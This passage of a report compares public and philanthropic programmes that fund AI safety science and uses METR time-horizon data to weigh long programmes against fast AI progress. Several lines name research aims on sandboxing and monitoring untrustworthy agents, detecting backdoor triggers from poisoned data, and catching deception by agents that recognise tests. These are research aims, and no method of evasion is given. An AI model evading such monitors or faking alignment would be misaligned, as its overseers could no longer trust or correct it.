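The accompanying report, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges, five for each of the three subjects in the Action Plan. In interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Many current methods show only that a feature was associated with the decision. DARPA also wants to automate explanations, but warns that this could produce fluent accounts that are not faithful to the model, a problem that XAI's user studies did not resolve.

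One control challenge is to build a secure sandbox, a closed environment for an AI agent that might not be trustworthy. Approving every action in advance would be too slow, so researchers might require approval only for the riskiest actions, and monitor the rest or check a sample of them afterwards. In robustness, DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet. It asks for ways to limit the harm from poisoned data, including tests that detect a hidden trigger when nobody can find the data that caused it.

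Several of the challenges would interest alignment researchers outside defence. DARPA wants tests for deception and goal drift that still work when an agent recognizes that it is being tested. It also wants models that can identify the limits of their competence and stop to request help when the stakes are high.

The list has nothing like the exams in HACMS, DARPA's earlier programme on unhackable vehicles. Each challenge has a "driving question" but no target score or date. That may be right for such a young science, and individual projects could set their own targets, but it will make the programme as a whole hard to judge.

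### How AI Forge chooses its projects

AI Forge also gives its manager less power than a typical DARPA programme does. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, a Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, a non-profit, negotiates the contracts. The winners have 12 months to do the work, and then demonstrate their results to the council. DARPA plans a new round about every six months.

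A university may submit only one idea per round, on one of the challenges, in no more than five pages. This keeps the competition manageable and helps smaller universities. But a university with four strong interpretability groups has to choose one of them or persuade them to apply together.

DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). In the first round, the limit was $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not computing. DARPA's announcements give no total for the programme, but ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million.

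A year is a short time for fundamental research, and the lead researcher has to spend only 20% of their time on the project. A professor who needs to recruit a doctoral student could lose much of the year before the student starts. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection, so it evidently prefers those that can move fast. The short projects suit teams that already have people and a promising result. They are less suitable for building a large shared tool, as an FRO would.

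Universities seem keen to take part. Nearly 130 responded to the request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first round has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but it is unclear whether any university has received money.

DARPA has revised its list of challenges for the second round. According to GovSignals, the new list has a fourth group, on assurance, which includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, a problem the first list put under interpretability. Controlling AI that does research and development by itself is now a separate challenge, whereas the first list mentioned rogue AI scientists only as one reason to build secure sandboxes. Controlling such AI is one of the main worries in AI safety, so the revision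 has made the programme somewhat more relevant to the field.

### NSF X-Labs

NSF's new programme is much larger and closer to the FRO model, but so far it does not cover AI safety. NSF (2025) announced it in December 2025 as Tech Labs, which would support full-time teams working outside the usual academic structures on problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve. In May 2026, NSF committed $1.5 billion over ten years to the programme, by then renamed X-Labs.

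Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he had followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs, and had long wondered whether the government could "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". Russell also knows the AI safety field, having helped to set up CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

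An X-Lab goes through several phases, with a go/no-go point between each and the next:

1. In Phase 0, which lasts 9 to 12 months, a team can receive up to $1.5 million to refine its plan, set milestones and design its organization.
2. In Phase 1, which lasts 24 to 36 months, it can receive up to $50 million a year to hire staff and build its technology.
3. In Phase 2, whose length varies, a successful team can refine its product or turn part of it into a separate venture.

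NSF expects a successful team to have found other support or finished its mission by the end of Phase 2, though NSF may fund a further phase if this is in the national interest. An X-Lab could get as much in one year as a large FRO gets over its whole life. But $1.5 billion over ten years averages $150 million a year, which would support only three labs at maximum funding.

NSF will also test whether each lab is independent. A lab's leaders must be able to make decisions in days, not weeks, and to hire people, spend money and change their technical approach without a parent organization's approval. The lab must own its inventions and must not share its board with a parent. These rules are aimed mostly at universities, but they could also be a problem for Convergent Research, because its FROs are subsidiaries and it sits on their boards. A Convergent FRO might have to become more independent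 before it could enter Phase 1.

Teams can renegotiate their milestones if the technology around them changes. NSF pays for each milestone only after accepting the work, so a new non-profit with no savings would need some easy early milestones or a donor willing to cover its costs until NSF pays.

NSF announced five topics in 2026:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging
- quantum systems
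- AI for physical systems, such as robots
- the link between the sequence of a protein or genome and what it does
- computing close to the physical limits of energy efficiency

None of these topics is AI safety. The robotics topic is the closest, because it covers how machines adapt to people and unpredictable surroundings, but its aim is to create new abilities. The biology topic requires a safety plan in which applicants assess whether their work could make an organism more dangerous and explain how they would prevent harm, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*.

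The five topics are the full set for 2026, but NSF accepted public suggestions for future topics until 30 October. Its rules exclude several obvious candidates for an AI safety topic. NSF will not fund a lab whose main product is a testbed, so a platform for evaluating models could be ineligible. It also excludes technologies that already attract substantial private investment, which probably rules out AI that writes proofs. A lab that pursued many approaches to alignment at once, as Resolution does, would not meet the requirement for a single clear mission.

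Tamper-proof hardware for checking how people use AI chips looks like a better fit, for much the same reasons it suits an FRO. NSF will not fund projects whose only obstacles are non-technical, but this one still has hard technical problems as well as political ones.

### Two British programmes with different purposes

The UK has two other public programmes that are more recognizably AI safety work. The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's grant fund, supports many small independent studies. Its first grants, announced in February 2026, went to 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers propose their own ideas, and the results don't need to fit together into one system. This suits a field where people still disagree about basic concepts, and one failed project has little effect on the others.

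ARIA's Scaling Trust, an ARPA-style programme with nearly £50 million, has a more definite goal. ARIA expects AI agents to negotiate, trade and work together on people's behalf, and wants them to do so securely even when they have no reason to trust one another. ARIA lists seven active projects on tools, and two further teams are working on theory. One team is embedding watermarks in robots' movements so that other machines can check which control program a robot is following. Another is studying "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

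ARIA has appointed one team to combine the others' tools into a complete application. The tools will also compete, under attack, in a contest called the Arena. This gives the Scaling Trust teams a common focus, much as the shared quadcopter did for the HACMS teams. ARIA awards further grants every quarter, so it can fill gaps as they appear. But secure communication between agents is only part of AI safety, because two agents could exchange authenticated messages while planning something their owners would oppose.

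| Programme | Main subject | Who chooses | Size of award | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control and robustness | A Governing Council | Up to $1.5m in the first round | First round closed |
| NSF X-Labs | Five topics, none on AI safety | NSF | Up to $1.5m, then up to $50m a year | First preparatory phases due to begin |
| Alignment Project | Alignment | The AI Security Institute | Typically £50,000 to £1m | 60 projects in the first round |
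| Scaling Trust | Secure cooperation between AI agents | ARIA | Varies, from a total of nearly £50m | First teams at work, further grants every quarter |

Canada, Germany and the EU do not appear to have an ARPA-style programme devoted to AI safety. Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It supports research through ordinary grants and is a partner in the Alignment Project. Germany has an agency on the ARPA model, SPRIND, but its recent Next Frontier AI competition is meant to create European rivals to the leading AI developers. The EU mostly pays for research on trustworthy AI through large consortia. In 2025 its AI Office also offered about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, but as a service contract rather than a research programme.

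### Do defence agencies fund defence problems?

Military and intelligence agencies helped choose AI Forge's problems, and its sponsors include the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command. DARPA says the programme exists to meet national security needs that companies neglect. One worry is that public money for AI safety will go to whatever the armed forces want.

The challenges provide some evidence of this. One concerns AI systems that keep learning after they enter service. DARPA starts from the position that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A civilian funder might first ask whether anyone should use a system that can change after it has passed its safety tests. DARPA also defines control as carrying out human intent, so a weapon that obeyed its operator perfectly would count as controlled, whatever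 the operator wanted it to do.

Success could also put more AI into dangerous roles. DARPA hypothesizes that this research will help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. If better tools made commanders more confident than the evidence justified, people could be less safe.

Much of the basic science, though, is the same for military and civilian AI. A method that finds a hidden trigger in a military model should also find one in a hospital's model. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, noted in its coverage of the Action Plan that unpredictable AI is hard to trust even when the stakes are lower. DARPA wants the results released under permissive open-source licences, so civilian researchers should be able to use them. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes the programme as a crucial step towards getting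 alignment research into government and military systems.

The objection is therefore more serious for control than for interpretability, where a good method is likely to be useful whoever paid for it. It also applies to eligibility, since lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign nationals need approval before the pitch phase. Many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad, so these rules will prevent some good people from leading projects and delay others.

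The best protection is other funders with other priorities. NSF could be one in the United States, but it is a partner in AI Forge and has not chosen a safety topic for X-Labs. In Britain, the Alignment Project lets researchers propose their own ideas, so they do not have to start from a list of military needs.

### Will the money arrive?

X-Labs depends heavily on future budgets. NSF makes its awards "subject to the availability of funds", and Congress sets the agency's budget each year. Current spending legislation expires on 11 December 2026. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* reports that senators, unlike the House of Representatives, have proposed a modest increase for NSF. The promise of $1.5 billion over ten years will also have to last through at least two presidential elections.

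The programme has fallen behind its first timetable. In December 2025 NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but the first written proposals were not due until July. NSF then planned to start Phase 0 for the sensing teams in November 2026 and Phase 1 in August 2027. Even if it keeps to these dates, no X-Lab will be fully funded until two years after the Action Plan.

The plan's supporters had also hoped for more. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded X-Labs, each receiving $10–50 million a year for seven years, at a total cost of $1.75–8.75 billion. Watney told Zhang that such large awards make choosing the right team more important, and that the programme is a real experiment only if it has some way to fail. NSF is creating an Office of Metascience to study new ways of funding research, and the office could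 compare X-Labs with ordinary grants. NSF has promised that the office will publish its findings.

AI Forge is probably less exposed to Congress, since its projects are tiny compared with DARPA's budget of more than $4 billion. But small projects are easy to drop. A new DARPA director could let the programme lapse after one or two rounds, and because its contracts last 12 months, nearly all its research would end within a year.

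## How do philanthropies use programme managers to fund safety science?

Philanthropies expect to spend far more on AI safety in 2026 than programmes like AI Forge or the Alignment Project will, and they don't need a legislature to approve the money. The estimates for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, describes many of its figures as best guesses, and the totals may include some money twice because some funders give through others. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about $1 billion of the 2026 total, more than ten times the whole budget of Safeguarded AI.

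Little philanthropic funding for safety science goes through ARPA-style programmes. Most of it pays for separate grants, chosen by staff called grantmakers or programme officers. Grantmakers have much of a DARPA programme manager's freedom before an award, but they usually do less than a DARPA manager after it.

### Freedom before the award

A grantmaker works on causes that a donor cares about, but may have as much freedom within them as an ARIA programme director. In a late 2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving said it relies heavily on its grantmakers' own views of individual grants and often of entire research agendas. It added that with more staff, the team could write more in public about the research it wants. Outsiders therefore have less written material to criticize than they do at ARIA,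 which publishes its theses.

Philanthropies can also move much faster. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2026, 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up a safety institute. By contrast, Convergent and ARIA took almost 15 months to choose two British FROs. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, an open-ended institute.

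After the award, a DARPA or ARPA-E manager can change a team's budget or timetable. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers suggest changes to their largest grantees, but their main influence is probably over whether a grantee gets another grant. This limited role is partly deliberate. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. ARPA-style managers do treat teams somewhat like subcontractors, because they need the teams' work to fit together.

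Coefficient also had too few grantmakers to steer each project as closely as Fisher steered HACMS. Its technical safety team had three when it placed the advert, and it made more than 200 grants in 2025, or over 65 per grantmaker. An ARIA director typically has 20 to 30 grants in a whole programme.

A grantmaker also answers to fewer people than an ARIA director does, mainly managers and donors. Donors can change their minds for reasons unrelated to progress. On 3 October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant recommendation it had announced three days earlier, because it objected to the researcher's public statements.

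### Four working variants

Philanthropies give grantmakers this freedom in different ways. Coefficient's staff ran a call for proposals in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also provides a research agenda and computing power. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, sets up temporary funds led by outside experts. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose the grants.

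| Case | Budget | Awards | Selection time | Duration | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's 2025 technical safety call | About $40m planned | Among the 200+ grants its team made that year | Two weeks for a first reply, then about two months from a full proposal | Usually 6 months to 2 years per project | Individual grants and yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 trustworthy AI call | Part of an estimated $20m for AI safety | None announced by 1 November | More than five months | 1–3 years per project | None yet |
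| Renaissance Philanthropy's funds | $268m raised for all its own programmes and funds in two years | Varies by fund | Varies by fund | Fixed term for each fund | Mainly money raised and projects launched |
| Manifund's 2025 regranting | $2.0m | 146 | Under a week at its fastest | Grants made over 15 months | Every grant, and a list of successes |

Staff and technical advisers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chose 21 research areas for its *Request for Proposals* and marked their favourites, such as experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. Applicants first sent 300 words, so they could find out with little work whether an idea had a chance. Open Philanthropy offered between $50,000 and $5 million for most projects and allowed applications for new FROs, though it set a higher bar for new organizations. It acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already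 knew.

The call helped raise Coefficient's technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. One $1.1 million award paid for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, to work with outside researchers. The call also drew more applications than the staff could handle. By November 2025 the team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals and wanted more grantmakers so it could reopen the call.

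Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals had three aims: understanding why models learn unwanted goals, finding better measurements and remedies, and overseeing systems more capable than people. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1–5 million or more for larger ones. Winners could also get time on Schmidt's computers, credits for commercial models and help from software engineers, which is useful to university groups that have good ideas but no engineers of their own.

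Parts of the call resemble an ARPA-style programme. Schmidt considered grouping the projects on oversight to speed up their progress. It also warned applicants that proposals often fail because they do not explain what people would learn if the project failed, which is close in spirit to the Heilmeier questions. Staff and external reviewers judged the proposals.

The deadline was 17 May 2026. Schmidt promised decisions that summer but had announced no awards by 1 November. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Manifund could not find anyone named as his successor. His departure may not have caused the delay, but a philanthropy that relies on one expert manager has the same weakness as ARIA.

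Renaissance Philanthropy's funds come closest to the ARPA model. The organization's *Funds* describes them in terms borrowed from private investment. Donors are "limited partners" who supply the money, and a field expert is the "general partner" who finds, funds and helps to build projects. Each fund has a thesis and a limited life. A donor can therefore support a coordinated programme without hiring scientific staff, and the expert does not need a permanent foundation.

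Renaissance says it mobilized $533 million in its first two years. About half, $265 million, went to other organizations, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *$268 million raised for its programs and funds*. The total is evidence that donors like the model, but it doesn't show how good the research is. Renaissance's funds cover subjects such as climate emergencies and education. The AI for Math Fund is probably the closest to AI safety. It pays for open-source tools and datasets that universities and companies often overlook, and some of these tools may also be useful for formal verification.

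In Manifund's 2025 regranting programme, thirteen regrantors gave away about $2 million, at an average of roughly $13,700 a grant. They included people working at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and METR, and each could decide on grants alone. These small grants fill a gap, because investigating a $10,000 grant can cost a big funder too much to be worthwhile. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000.

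Regrantors do not have to pursue a common goal. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $365,000 for Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, but also $100,000 for a feature film and smaller sums for an AI safety musical. Each regrantor has as much freedom as a DARPA manager, but the lack of a common goal makes regranting the least like an ARPA-style programme.

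Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, the alignment group whose researchers helped found Resolution. Four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in 2023, when it was just starting. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* treats the grants as an investment and calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. The calculation values Timaeus by how much Coefficient later gave to Resolution, so it shows that the regrantors spotted a team that a bigger funder would want to support. That is useful, but Resolution's research could still fail.

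Products that people use are better evidence of what regranting can achieve. Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, from two regrantors and now makes open-source interpretability software that DeepMind and Anthropic use. A $190,000 regrant paid consultants to help a doctoral student and an undergraduate write 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge, which became a standard test of whether such knowledge has been removed from a model. Manifund picked these examples from more than 300 grants, so they show regranting's best results rather than its typical ones.

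### Four ways to spend £10 million

Suppose a donor has £10 million for detecting hidden goals in AI models, the subject of the invented proposal discussed earlier. The budgets below are illustrative, and only the average grant sizes in the staff-led call and in regranting roughly follow the real cases.

| Variant | How the money might go | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-led call | 16 grants averaging £600,000, and £400,000 for staff | Methods the staff do not recognize as promising, and work to combine the results |
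| Research agenda with computing | Four university collaborations at £1.75m each, £2m for computing and £1m for engineers and reviewers | Quick experiments, and people who cannot wait half a year for an answer |
| Fund run by a hired expert | 12 teams at £500,000 each, £3m held back for the best of them, and £1m for the expert and independent testers | Anything outside the expert's thesis, including the right answer if the thesis is wrong |
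| Regranting | 50 people with £190,000 each, making about 950 grants of £10,000, and £500,000 for running costs | Expensive engineering, and a fair test of the methods against one another |

The hired expert looks best for this problem, because somebody has to give every team the same sealed test models and stop funding the detectors that fail. A staff-led call could fund equally good teams, but its manager would probably be busy reviewing the next 50 applications. Schmidt's approach would suit detectors that need a lot of computing.

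Regranting would be more useful a year earlier, before anyone knows which methods deserve a proper test, because a £10,000 regrant is enough for a student to try an odd idea. But at the scale in the table, regranting would need more than twice the 22 regrantors Manifund has used since 2023. A sensible donor might spend £500,000 on regrants first, then hire an expert to test the most promising results.

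### A lot of money from a few people

Coefficient accounted for about 72% of the 2025 total across the funders on Manifund's list and about 54% of the 2026 estimates. The donors are less varied than this fall suggests, because Dustin Moskovitz supports several funders. He and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. He also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is a donor to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expected to give away about $45 million in its first round.

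A grantee can therefore have several funders and still depend on one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents commitments from five principal supporters as a way to protect a safety laboratory's independence. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies public grant records, lists a three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted this grant in its total, as seems likely, most of the money came from one source.

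When one donor is this important, a mistake by a handful of staff can leave a whole line of research without money. Researchers may also avoid criticizing the donor or proposing ideas that its staff dislike. In Coefficient's defence, it began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few others would, and the field would be much smaller without it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wants to attract more donors. In 2025, Coefficient more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than its main partner, to over $200 million across all its causes.

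New donors may bring other conflicts of interest. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to become the second-largest funder in 2026, with about $250 million. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees promote. These rules reduce the risk of a conflict, but the field would be safer with several large donors who disagreed with one another.

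### Friends, colleagues and grantees

Grantmakers and grantees in AI safety often know each other. In his 2025 letter, Berger disclosed that his wife had joined MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient has supported since 2019. One Manifund regrantor gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. FAR.AI has used $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make its own grants. *Grantmaking* explains that FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, because it cannot evaluate more. This may exclude talented outsiders who don't know any of those experts.

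The defence is that these people know the work. A researcher at Apollo can probably judge a proposal about deceptive models better than a neutral official could, and may hear about it months earlier. DARPA also hires its managers from the fields they fund, but it limits the risk with short terms and red teams. A safety philanthropy could rotate its grantmakers and pay critics to test what its grantees produce.

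Outside advice helps a funder only if the advisers are independent enough of it. After complaints about its 2026 round, SFF set up a panel of nine organizations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFF has named four of the nine, including FAR.AI, which lists SFF among its principal supporters. The panel has no power over decisions, so FAR.AI cannot block a rival's grant, but its opinions are not fully independent.

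Outsiders can do little to check these decisions because little information about them is public. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors. On 1 November 2026, Coefficient's public database still did not include the Resolution grant, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the $130 million or more in AI resilience grants that it was finalizing in June. Manifund does publish every regrant with the regrantor's reasons, but it recommends that people make sensitive grants through other funders.

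Nobody seems to have studied a safety philanthropy's internal records as Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E's, and a published list of grants is no substitute for that kind of evaluation. A funder could make such a study possible by recording, before each award, what it expects the grantee to achieve, and later publishing how often it was right. It could also track what became of the best proposals it rejected. It could do both without revealing sensitive projects while they were under way.

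### Not enough grantmakers?

Coefficient says it is limited mainly by staff time rather than money. In spring 2026 it advertised more than ten jobs for grantmakers and senior generalists in AI safety and biosecurity. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of its staff, reports that Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned and extended its deadline because too few had applied. The post estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

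Besides choosing between applications, Coefficient increasingly looks for a gap, designs an organization to fill it and persuades somebody to run it. It closed one call for proposals to free staff for this work. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new safety organizations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on their stage. Starting organizations this way is much like the work Convergent does before an FRO exists, and it takes far more time per dollar than renewing a grant.

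People qualified to be programme managers have other options. Coefficient advertised technical grantmaker jobs at about $126,000 to $287,000 a year, while some of the people it wants could earn millions at an AI company. Funders also hire from one another, which is how Schmidt lost Belinsky.

A commenter on the recruitment post, who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, doubted that the shortage was as severe as Coefficient claimed. He named five well-known organizations that could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary grantmakers spend a month or two investigating and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

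The post's author replied that a good organization may lack money because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to investigate it again. The author also expected the new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and creating organizations. This answer is reasonable for new organizations, which need founders and close attention, but less convincing for established ones waiting in a queue. A part-time expert could probably decide whether to renew a grant to a group whose work is already well known in the field.

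Several funders already use part-timers. SFF lets about 40 people make quick grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed. That seems right for small grants, but a part-timer is unlikely to spend six months finding a chief executive for a new laboratory.

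Training could help with the harder job. MATS offers a fellowship in which people investigate grants under a Coefficient grantmaker. Renaissance's Big if True Science accelerator teaches scientists to design programmes for 10 to 15 groups working on one problem. Its fellows have gone on to organizations including Germany's SPRIND. Neither will produce experienced managers quickly. In the meantime, Coefficient could let a few temporary grantmakers allocate $10 million to organizations in its queue and have its own staff independently judge a sample of the same cases. If the two groups mostly agreed, Coefficient could leave many renewals to temporary staff and have its permanent grantmakers build what is missing.

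## Can multi-year programmes keep pace with frontier AI?

Hiring a programme manager, writing a thesis and choosing teams can take a year or two, and the research then takes several more. AI models change a great deal in that time, and a measure from METR, an independent evaluator, gives a rough idea of how much.

### How far AI moves during a programme

A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks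 are, not how long the agent works alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about one working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Both figures come from The Information's coverage of METR's November update. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026).

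If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a programme of *T* months.

| Commitment | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-week sprint at ARIA | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| A 12-month AI Forge project | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Safeguarded AI, 42 months | 64-fold | About 1,450-fold |
| A five-year FRO | About 380-fold | About 33,000-fold |

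Suppose a 42-month programme starts now and the best models can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. At the slower rate, models would be able to complete tasks of about 2,560 hours by the programme's end, or 15 months of full-time work. At the faster rate, they would reach about 58,000 hours, or 29 years. METR has no tasks that long, so the 29-year figure is not a literal forecast. But a manager who plans for one rate may well have funded the wrong work if progress follows the other.

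A job that takes one person a year, or about 50 working weeks, is between five and six doublings away. Models would be able to do it in about 23 months at the faster rate and about 40 at the slower. A manager deciding today whether to budget for a specialist in the programme's third year cannot know whether a model will be able to do the job by then.

Small errors in the doubling time also matter more as the forecast gets longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring for a one-year forecast. Over 42 months, however, changing a four-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives a range of about 750-fold to 3,250-fold growth.

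Even one-year forecasts of AI progress go wrong. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought these forecasts were much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty in that measurement ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR, and few programme managers will know the data better.

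### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most research because each is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that software can score. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic test. A 50% success rate is also too low for work in which failures are hard to spot.

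The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 version of the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

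Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work seems to be harder for AI than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a different index of AI ability, so the exact multiples are uncertain, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, a constant 33-fold gap would amount to only five doublings, or 20 months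 at the faster rate, which a programme manager could treat as a delay. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would be a much stronger reason to keep long programmes.

Two smaller tests support this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is a large part of AI safety work, so this result matters more to a safety funder than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

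### Research speed inside Anthropic

An outside programme also has to account for how fast developers improve their models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

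In the main published measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of a general index of AI ability, Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

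A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple argument for this:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If computing grows no faster than before, progress from better methods has to triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
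2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, and the computing is fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about tenfold.

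Cotra calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. The second step implies that a safety team with plenty of AI help but few chips for experiments will gain much less than tenfold.

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in two years as it used to make in four, and a two-year outside programme has to keep up with that. However, the estimate is about capabilities, and safety research at the company may not have sped up equally. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

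### Which research does faster AI help or replace?

A single growth rate is a poor guide to a whole programme, because faster AI affects different kinds of work differently.

| Effect of faster AI | Example | What a manager might do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it redundant | Building special models to write proofs for Safeguarded AI | Stop early or never start |
| Makes it cheaper | Machine-learning experiments with a clear score | Run many more of them |
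| Makes it more valuable | Proof checkers and tools for writing specifications | Start early and publish |
| Leaves it unaffected | Persuading a power company to install a verified firewall | Start now, because waiting will not shorten it |

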